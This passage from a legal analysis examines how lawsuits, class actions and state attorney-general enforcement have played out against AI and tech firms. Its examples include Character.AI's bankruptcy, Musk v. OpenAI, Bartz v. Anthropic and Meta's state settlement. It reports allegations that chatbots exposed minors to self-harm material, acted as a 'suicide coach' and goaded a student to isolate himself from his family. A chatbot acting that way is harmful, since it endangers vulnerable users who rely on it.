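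Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. The state wants $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The families alleged similar facts, but the state can prove that the marketing was deceptive without showing that the chatbot caused any particular child's injury.

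Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The company also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

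Injured users who had not settled by then were in a poor position because the company had more than $50 million in debt. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app, and other consideration that brought the bid to over $32 million. The Walt Disney Company offered another $20 million in cash to license some of the technology, bringing the cash total to $44.7 million. If the company kept losing money at the same rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the sale's planned closing on December 31. Unless the buyer takes over much of the debt, creditors without collateral will probably recover only part of what they are owed.

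A bankruptcy sale can also give the buyer the business without its legal problems. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies announced that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. A new owner would inherit the chatbots and the users, and could drop the ban on open-ended chats for minors.

On October 14, 40 attorneys general warned in a notice to the bankruptcy court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future purchaser could reverse them. Two years of private litigation, five settlements and a state investigation had not produced a public, binding order keeping children out of open-ended conversations with the chatbots.

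The attorneys general then turned to Character.AI's plan to sell the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the states had set nine conditions for a sale and that the draft contract contained none of them. The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its proposed agreement neither required it to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

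In November, 42 attorneys general objected and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations. Smirks and Pangs won the auction, but on different terms. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. The company gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the states' objections contributed to the decision.

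The exclusion covers accounts and data, and it still depended on the judge's approval at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8. The buyer will also acquire the AI models, which may have been trained on children's conversations. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that nobody has established whether Setzer's chats were among the training data. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well, citing cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained information.

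As for the ban on open-ended chats, users have the company's assurance that the buyer is committed to high safety standards. Statutes such as California's SB 243 also protect them and apply to whoever operates the service. The states relied on such laws in their objection, arguing that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards those laws require.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Garcia had to weigh her family's interests against the cost and strain of continuing her lawsuit, but Musk could afford to litigate for as long as he liked. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, donated $38 million to it, left about three years later and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission for profit.

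Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning a failure to use money or property for the charitable purpose it was given for. He also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping with the breach when it invested $10 billion in 2023. He wanted about $150 billion paid to charity, Altman removed from the board and OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business reversed.

OpenAI disputed Musk's right to bring the claim. Under the traditional rule, a person who gives money to a charity cannot sue over how the charity uses it, because the state's attorney general enforces charitable purposes for the public. To sue, a donor needs some additional interest, such as having created a trust on agreed terms. Musk argued that his early communications with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial, but a donor with less written evidence might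 not get that far.

The limitation period ended Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so a claim that arose before August 2021 was too late. OpenAI argued that the period began well before then, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its limit on investors' profits.

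OpenAI tried twice before trial to have the case thrown out because the claims were too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused both times because the answer depended on disputed facts. The parties therefore went through discovery and a three-week trial before anyone resolved a question that could have ended the case in its first few months if the facts had been clearer. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They took less than two hours to find the claims too late. In another phase of the trial, an expert had just begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when a clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

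The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims. She did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust or whether they breached it by restructuring. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive and accused Musk of holding back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical and said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo is right that the verdict left that question open. But limitation periods protect a charity's employees and investors, who would find it hard to plan if a donor could challenge its structure many years later.

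Molo said that Musk would appeal. In May, the appeal looked unlikely to succeed, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) quotes the judge as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". Even a successful appeal on timing would only give Musk another chance to prove the breach.

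Musk's delay did not limit what public authorities could do. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reached their own agreements with OpenAI over the restructuring in 2025.

### The injury lawsuits over ChatGPT

OpenAI also faces lawsuits from families who blame ChatGPT for deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, claim ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for their son. Another family alleges that it goaded a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas into ignoring his relatives before he died by suicide. OpenAI has denied its product was responsible for Raine's death.

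California has grouped ChatGPT injury cases into a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. An order of February 20, 2026 authorized appointing one judge to manage them under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". With coordination, courts in several counties don't have to hear the same preliminary arguments. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and lawyer and decides for itself whether to settle.

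This order organizes the cases, and a judge can manage a product liability case for years before ruling that there was no product. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into the order when they call it a further sign that courts are willing to accept product liability arguments against AI companies.

Coordination makes it more likely that at least one family will get a ruling. If OpenAI pays the first family to drop its case just before trial, the judge can move on to the next case, and by then the remaining families' lawyers may already have much of the evidence they need. Lawsuits over social media, which California courts also coordinated, reached a verdict this way in March 2026, when a jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. But a developer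 with enough money can try to settle with everyone. Character.AI and Google settled with families in four states in the same week.

In October 2026, attorneys general in eight states also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Those cases can continue even if every family settles.

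### What one plaintiff can and cannot do

Individual lawsuits are the best available way to compensate a seriously injured person, because civil penalties go to the state and class actions divide the money among many people. Victims and their lawyers also have a strong incentive to find a defendant who can pay. Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, whereas Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders. Once Character Technologies was bankrupt, suing Google as well could have been worth more to a plaintiff than any ruling on the law. The settlement terms are undisclosed, so it is impossible to tell how well the families did or which company paid them.

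Lawsuits can also compel disclosure, but the public often sees the information only if the case reaches trial. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal from OpenAI's early days and questioned him about an entry in which he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman also revealed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Former board members testified about why they had fired Altman in 2023. All of this is now available to regulators, investors and other plaintiffs, even though Musk lost. The Garcia case settled before a trial could make Character.AI's and Google's internal documents public.

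Garcia made up for some of this by speaking publicly. She attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss to her written Senate Judiciary Committee testimony so that senators could read the company's legal arguments (Garcia, 2025). The state investigations that followed her lawsuit probably did more for other children than a damages award would have, because they put 40 attorneys general in a position to intervene when the company went bankrupt. A private plaintiff had no comparable power to set conditions on the sale of 21 million people's data.

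However, this depended on attorneys general taking an interest. A teenager's death attracts more attention from reporters and politicians than an inaccurate transparency report does. When a breach causes less visible harm, a lawsuit may end in a confidential settlement without any public official pursuing the matter. That outcome is also the hardest to study, because unpublicized settlements leave little evidence of what the company did.

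The two plaintiffs' choices were reasonable from their own point of view. Garcia had no obligation to spend more years in court so that other families could have a precedent. Musk may have had commercial as well as charitable reasons for suing when he did. But the public had an interest in whether chatbot companies are liable for defective designs and whether OpenAI's restructuring was lawful, and in each case one person decided when to start and whether to stop. Giving victims more money for lawyers would help those who cannot afford to sue, but it would not have changed the result in either case, because Garcia chose to settle and Musk, who had enough money, filed too late.

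## Relying on class actions

Garcia and Musk each controlled a lawsuit that mattered to many other people. In a class action, one result binds everyone in the same position, and the lawyers can often continue after one plaintiff leaves. Pooling claims also makes small losses worth suing over. In Case B, where two million users lost $3 each, a law firm that won the full $6 million and took a quarter of it would earn $1.5 million.

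The law firm that advances the costs also runs the case and often finds the named plaintiffs. Most class members do nothing and first hear of the lawsuit when a settlement notice arrives. Enforcement of the duty therefore depends on whether a firm expects the case to be profitable.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court, and most states have similar rules. A lawsuit begins as a "proposed" class action, and other people have no formal part in it until a judge certifies the class. The rule's text, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, sets four conditions for certification. The class must be too large for everyone to join individually, its members must share a question of law or fact, the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and the named plaintiffs must protect the other members'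 interests fairly. If the class wants money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

The test about individual questions excludes many of the most serious injuries from class actions. Whether a chatbot caused a teenager's death depends on that teenager's history and conversations, so a judge is unlikely to try many such deaths as a single class action. It is far easier to certify a class over a billing fault that affected every customer in the same way.

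When a certified class seeks money, its members must receive notice and a chance to opt out, meaning leave the class and keep the right to sue alone. Anyone who ignores the notice stays in the class. The FTC staff report *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) explains that the court must order individual notice to every member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort. Letters were long the standard method, but the committee note in NCLC's *FRCP 23 2018 Amendments Redline* (2019) recognizes that newer technology may sometimes be a reliable alternative. Most cases settle well before trial, often before certification, so a single notice usually covers both the certification and the settlement.

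The judge must then hold a hearing and decide whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The hearing matters because the plaintiffs' lawyers and the defendant, until then opponents, now both want the settlement approved. Judges look for signs of collusion, such as a "clear sailing" clause, in which the defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee request. Class members can object, but they rarely do. In the settlements the FTC staff studied, about three in every million people notified objected.

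The judge also sets the lawyers' fee, either as a percentage of the settlement fund or as the hours worked times an hourly rate. Lawyers call that product the lodestar, and the judge can multiply it again to reward risk or a good result.

### When the named plaintiff settles or loses interest

A class action is most vulnerable before the court certifies the class. Until then, a named plaintiff can settle alone, and since 2003 Rule 23 has not required a judge to approve the settlement. It does not bind anyone else, but the lawsuit ends unless another plaintiff takes over. Judges do not have to let the lawyers bring in a replacement, but they often do.

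A defendant may try to end a class action by offering the named plaintiff everything they could win. Campbell-Ewald, a marketing company working for the US Navy, offered Jose Gomez $1,503 for each unwanted text message, slightly more than the statutory maximum. Gomez let the offer lapse. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an unaccepted offer does not end the case. But the Court left open what would happen if a defendant deposited the full amount for the plaintiff and the judge then entered judgment.

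If the judge refuses to certify a class, the named plaintiff may still be able to appeal that refusal after their own claim has expired. In *United States Parole Commission v. Geraghty* (1980), a prisoner challenged the federal parole guidelines and was released while his appeal was pending. The Supreme Court let him continue to argue that the trial judge should have certified a class. The ruling is less likely to help when the plaintiff has settled, because a plaintiff who gives up every interest in the case usually has no basis for an appeal.

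After certification, losing the named plaintiff harms the case much less. Carol Sosna challenged an Iowa rule that made new residents wait a year before filing for divorce. By the time her case reached the Supreme Court, she had lived in Iowa long enough to file and had already divorced elsewhere. The Court held in *Sosna v. Iowa* (1975) that the certified class had a legal interest separate from hers, so the case could continue, though the class then lost. If a named plaintiff stops responding to the lawyers at this stage, they can ask the judge to appoint another class member. Any settlement of the class's claims needs the judge's approval, so the defendant can't end the case by paying one person.

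Limitation periods make a named plaintiff's early departure more serious. Under *American Pipe & Construction Co. v. Utah* (1974), filing a class action in federal court pauses the limitation period for individual suits by class members, but under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) it does not pause the period for a new class action. Suppose the limitation period is two years, and a named plaintiff files a class action after one year and settles 18 months later, with no class certified. It is then too late for any other member to start a new class action. Each still has a year left to sue alone, but that right is worthless to someone who lost $3.

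### Arbitration clauses

Many companies prevent class actions through terms of service that require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and to bring claims only as individuals. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against class-action waivers in consumer contracts.

Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who could each recover at most $38,549, although proving the claim required an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars. The majority reasoned that the merchants still had the right to pursue their claim, even if doing so was not worth the expense. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to ban class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, but Congress repealed the rule before companies had to comply.

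AI developers differ on whether users must arbitrate disputes. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms for US users and the Microsoft agreement covering its Copilot assistant both required arbitration and waived class actions. OpenAI let users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few people are likely to read the terms that closely. Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general terms sent disputes to California courts and had no arbitration clause. Companies can rewrite their terms, so whether a class action is possible can depend on which version applied to the users in question.

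Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the arbitration fees, which can exceed the amounts in dispute. OpenAI anticipated this in its terms, which grouped similar claims into batches when 25 or more claimants used the same or similar lawyers.

An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. Authors whose books a developer copied usually have not, and neither have state attorneys general. Children are a harder case, because minors can often cancel their contracts. Another mother who testified alongside Garcia in the Senate in 2025 said Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. The company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

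### Members without a concrete injury

A class can also shrink because some of its members suffered no concrete injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,000. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could recover for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to outside businesses. The other 6,332, or 77 percent of the class, had false alerts in files that no business had seen. Congress had given people a right to sue over this kind of carelessness, but the Court held that they must also have suffered concrete harm.

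The ruling affects duties that protect people against a risk. If a developer illegally stores millions of private conversations but nobody misuses them, many users may be unable to recover damages in federal court. State courts can apply looser rules on standing, so the same claim may survive there. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people. It took up the question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

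A recent lawsuit against OpenAI could face both obstacles. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in California on October 13, 2026, over the company's acquisition of children's data. If the children had accounts, OpenAI may argue that its terms require arbitration. It may also argue that collecting the data harmed nobody. Until a judge certifies a class, a settlement with this family could end the lawsuit for everyone else, although a judge would normally have to approve the children's part of the settlement.

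### Bartz v. Anthropic

Neither obstacle prevented the largest class settlement against an AI developer so far. In August 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. According to the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen in 2021 and at least two million from another, PiLiMi, in 2022, knowing they were pirated.

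Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that fair use, a legal exception to copyright, covered training AI models on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a library of pirated copies. The main claim left was about downloading the pirated copies, and it suited a class action because Anthropic had treated every author in the same way.

In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup approved a class covering LibGen and PiLiMi. He refused to certify one for Books3, a third pirate collection with 196,640 files, because many of its filenames, such as "math", did not reliably identify the book. He also rejected a class for the scanned books. The order shows that a class can easily replace its representatives. Bartz and Johnson had transferred their rights to companies they owned or co-owned, so Alsup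 found they could no longer represent the class and accepted the companies instead.

Anthropic's lawyers argued that the case did not need a class. Under copyright law, a court can award at least $750 for most infringements, whatever the owner lost, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The lawyers said Congress had designed these awards "to give litigation value to each individual case", Daily Journal reported. But $750 would not pay for a contested copyright case, and an author could not count on much more. Judge Alsup relied on a Supreme Court opinion that described a class action as turning small recoveries into "something worth someone's (usually an attorney's) labor".

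Certification greatly increased what Anthropic stood to lose. Awards for the 482,460 books on the parties' final list would have totaled about $362 million at the usual minimum and more than $72 billion at the maximum. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification, but it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025, before the court ruled.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book before costs and fees, with authors and publishers splitting the money. By April, owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the books. Only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books, arrived on time.

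The judge enforced the opt-out deadline strictly. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to leave the class more than four months after it passed. She refused, because the settlement administrator had sent several notices to his correct address. She made an exception for a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the English notice.

The first payments were due to go out in the week of November 23, 2026. Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says they would cover about 70 percent of what each claimant was owed. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts the first payment at about $2,203.56 per book, which implies a total of nearly $3,150. Claimants can receive more than the advertised $3,000 because they also share the money that other owners did not claim.

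In return, class members released their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. They kept any claims over what its AI models produce and over anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of unlisted books kept all their claims, but many of those claims are worth little. The class covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines, and an owner who missed those deadlines usually cannot get the statutory awards that made this case valuable.

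The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, except any it has a duty to preserve as evidence. Some authors wanted the judge to order AI models deleted or impose a licensing system, but she found that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic said that the two pirated collections were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling that training is fair use, or his decision to certify the class. No jury decided whether the infringement was willful. Other courts must still address these questions, some of them in lawsuits by copyright owners who chose to sue separately. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) cites the suits by Chicken Soup for the Soul and by Carreyrou as examples.

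### How many members get paid

The claims rate in *Bartz* was exceptional. For its 2019 report, the FTC staff required seven large settlement administrators to supply data on their biggest consumer cases, mainly from 2013 to 2015. The final sample had 149 settlements, of which 124 required at least some members to file a claim and had enough data to calculate a claims rate. The staff excluded eight of those 124 because the number of claims exceeded the number of people notified.

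In the remaining 116 settlements, the median claims rate was 9 percent. When the staff weighted each settlement by the number of people notified, the average was only 4 percent, because larger settlements tended to have lower claims rates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found a similar median of 8 percent in 105 settlements over financial products.

Administrators approved about 86 percent of claims, and people cashed about 77 percent of the checks. Multiplying these figures by the 4 percent claims rate suggests that roughly three in every 100 people notified received money. Only about one in 10,000 opted out. Most of the other class members therefore gave up their legal claims without receiving any money.

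Some people who received a notice were not eligible to claim, which makes the claims rate look too low, while others claimed after seeing an advertisement, which makes it look too high. The sample came from the largest cases of large administrators, so it may not represent consumer class actions generally. The study also can't show what causes people to claim. Settlements that mailed a full packet with a claim form had average claims rates of about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent for email, but companies that can mail packets may have better records of their customers. The study didn't measure whether the defendants behaved better afterwards.

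The *Bartz* figure is not directly comparable either, because it counts books, and a single publisher can claim many of them. The authors' lawyers also had unusually good contact information and help from writers' organizations. The $3,000 payments may not explain the figure, since the FTC staff found no significant relationship between payment size and claims rate in their sample, where the typical payment was $69.

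The claim form is probably a large part of the problem. When the FTC sends refund checks directly to known customers in its own cases, 67 percent cash them, but when people must apply, usually only 5 to 20 percent do. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer advocacy group, concluded from the report that settlements should pay members without a claim form whenever possible. An AI developer with a record of every subscriber's payments could easily pay subscribers this way, but paying people whose data it had collected from public websites would be much harder.

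### Whether it matters who gets the money

Low claims rates support the most common complaint about class actions, that they mainly benefit lawyers. Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, analyzed 110 consumer fraud settlements that federal courts approved from 2010 to 2018. It found that where class members had to file claims, they received on average only 23 percent of the settlement amount. Across all types of settlement, more than 60 percent of the money went to lawyers or others outside the class.

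The usual reply is that deterrence depends on what the defendant pays, whoever receives it. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, and Gary Friedman, a practicing lawyer, made this argument in 2006. If a company gains $6 million by overcharging people and then must pay $6 million, it has no reason to overcharge people again, even if the entire sum goes to lawyers and a charity. This argument works well for losses of a few dollars, where compensation barely matters to the victim, but it is much weaker when the victims need the money.

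Relying on class actions also assumes that the defendant pays the advertised amount. Suppose a settlement offers up to $10 million but pays only people who file claims, and the company keeps the rest. If class members claim 4 percent of the money, they receive $400,000. With a $2.5 million fee for the lawyers, the company pays $2.9 million plus administrative costs, less than a third of the advertised amount. In *Bartz*, none of the $1.5 billion could go back to Anthropic, so a low claims rate would not have saved it any money.

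Lawyers may also settle for too little. Suppose a firm on a 25 percent fee can settle today for $20 million, or spend another 10,000 hours and settle for $40 million. If the firm's time costs $600 an hour, the extra work would cost it $6 million and earn it only $5 million, even though the class would gain another $15 million after fees. When several firms have filed similar class actions, the defendant can also look for the one willing to settle for the least. The judge's review is the main safeguard against both problems, but the judge sees only the proposed deal and has to guess what a more patient firm would have won.

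Judges have more control over fees. The lawyers in *Bartz* first asked for $300 million and later reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund, by multiplying a lodestar of $27.1 million by 3.75. Authors Alliance calculated that the award came to about $2,953 an hour. She also withheld a tenth of the fee until the parties account for how they distributed the money. Two other law firms that worked on the case received nothing and have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

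A firm earns nothing when it loses, so a fee that looks excessive after a victory may be necessary to get the next case started. If the lodestar roughly reflects what a firm's time is worth, a multiplier of 3.75 makes a case worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 27 percent (1 ÷ 3.75). The authors' lawyers brought a new kind of claim whose outcome was uncertain. If judges cut multipliers to 2, firms would need at least an even chance of winning, and they would bring fewer untested claims against AI developers.

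## Relying on attorneys general to enforce consumer law

A state attorney general avoids most of the obstacles that stop class actions. The office doesn't need a judge to certify a class, arbitration clauses don't bind it, and it can usually sue over a deceptive practice without finding anyone who lost money. It can also take cases that wouldn't earn a law firm a fee. But a victim generally cannot force the office to sue.

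### How a state brings a case

Attorneys general usually sue businesses under laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices, known as UDAP laws. Congress passed the first in 1938 for the FTC to enforce. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) explains that states began adopting their own in the 1960s, partly because the federal law gave consumers no right to sue, and that every state had one by 1981. Private parties can also sue under the state laws, but in most states the attorney general is the only public enforcer.

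Consumer laws ban "unfair" or "deceptive" conduct in general terms, so an attorney general can apply a statute from the 1970s to a chatbot. But such broad terms make it harder for companies to predict what is illegal, especially when dozens of offices interpret similar wording.

An attorney general's investigation often starts with a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The attorney general can therefore read a developer's internal tests before deciding whether to sue. Private plaintiffs have no such power, so a parent who suspects that the tests contradict the developer's advertising must normally file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss before seeing them.

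If the evidence is strong, the company may sign an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a settlement that often involves no lawsuit. Otherwise the state can file a complaint with a consent judgment, or fight the case in court. Most state enforcers cannot impose penalties themselves, so they need the company's agreement or a court's ruling.

A court can order the company to change its conduct, compensate consumers and pay civil penalties. The statutes set these penalties per violation, so the total can depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount in the statute. Kentucky wants $2,000 per willful violation from Character.AI. At that rate, the developer in Case B could owe $4 billion if the court found the overcharging willful and counted each of the two million overcharged users as a violation. If the court counted the billing fault as one violation, the maximum would be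 $2,000. Judges generally have discretion over the final figure.

Consumer law can sometimes apply to a breach that has hurt nobody, as in Case C. A state could argue that a developer deceived its customers by promising safety measures it did not carry out. The state normally has to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. This is easier to show for an advertisement that calls a chatbot safe for children than for a technical safety framework that few customers read.

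### What a private settlement leaves to the state

After a family settles, the state can still seek penalties and a court order, as Kentucky did with Character.AI, because the state never agreed to the family's release of claims. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). An employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer, but the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had not, so the agency could sue in court, even for money that would go to the employee.

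Refunds are different because the state seeks them for people who may already have been paid. IntelliGender, which sold a test that supposedly predicted the sex of an unborn baby, settled a class action over the test's accuracy. California then sued the company for penalties, an injunction and refunds. In *California v. IntelliGender* (2014), a federal appeals court let the state pursue the penalties and the injunction but not the refunds, because the class settlement had already resolved the buyers' claims.

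Customers who settled for too little may therefore get nothing more from a state lawsuit, even if the state wins. The company can still face a large penalty, so the private settlement may not weaken deterrence much. But the company will probably argue that it has already paid for its mistake, and a judge may consider that when setting the penalty.

A state's settlement can also limit private claims. A person who accepts a refund from the settlement may have to sign a release, and some courts have treated consumers as bound by the outcome when an attorney general sued to recover their losses. The settlement's wording therefore matters to anyone with a pending lawsuit.

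### The states' lawsuit against Meta

Beginning in 2021, nearly every attorney general in the country took part in an investigation of social media companies, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. On October 24, 2023, a large group of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had designed features that caused compulsive use by teenagers, misled the public about the dangers and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The states brought the first two claims under their own consumer laws and the third under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that states can enforce alongside the FTC.

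Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The states instead sued Meta over its own product design, business practices and statements, and Massachusetts courts had already let a similar claim proceed (Fortune, 2026).

Meta had more reason to settle by the summer of 2026. It had lost two prominent court cases over harm to young users that spring, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026). The states' trial opened in Oakland on August 18 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first as a test for the others. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, as well as changes to the platforms.

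The trial was supposed to last through October, but the parties announced a settlement on August 26. They had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge approved the consent judgment the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The judgment covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. Earlier that month, a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to address harms to young people.

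### What Meta agreed to

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Even the full $17.1 billion is less than 9 percent of the $200 billion that four states alone had sought, though a judge might have awarded far less than they demanded.

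Calvert explains that Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and each pay about $5.3 billion. The states would then collect roughly $16 billion more from the three companies, which gives them a strong reason to pursue Google and TikTok. Meta would also benefit if its rivals accepted similar restrictions, because teenagers would have less reason to leave its platforms for theirs.

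Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps will block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. If competitors accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that is not personalized. It must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours.

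These rules work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Within a year it must check users' ages. A commercially available method may misclassify as adults no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Meta's own methods may have higher error rates at first, but after two years the limits are 5 percent and 10 percent.

Meta and a committee of up to six state attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor to monitor compliance. The auditor can examine internal documents and raw data, interview staff and report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would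 have to trust the states' judgment about whether the changes are working.

One clause could weaken the restrictions. If a state later settles comparable claims with a competitor on more favorable terms, it must adjust its deal with Meta to match. A state that accepts a lenient settlement with TikTok might therefore have to relax its rules for Instagram.

### Who benefits and who still has to sue

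None of the money goes directly to teenagers who say Instagram injured them. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. Its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it, but the settlement earmarks that money for preventing or treating harm to young people. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) put that state's payment at about $117 million.

Injured users and school districts can continue their own lawsuits. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the deal does not directly affect the thousands of cases they have filed. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, reports that in May 2026 Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school-district case scheduled for a federal trial. It says the next case, brought by the Tucson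 Unified School District, is due for trial in January 2027. Users and districts can use evidence that the states made public at trial, but the states' settlement gives them no ruling that Meta broke the law.

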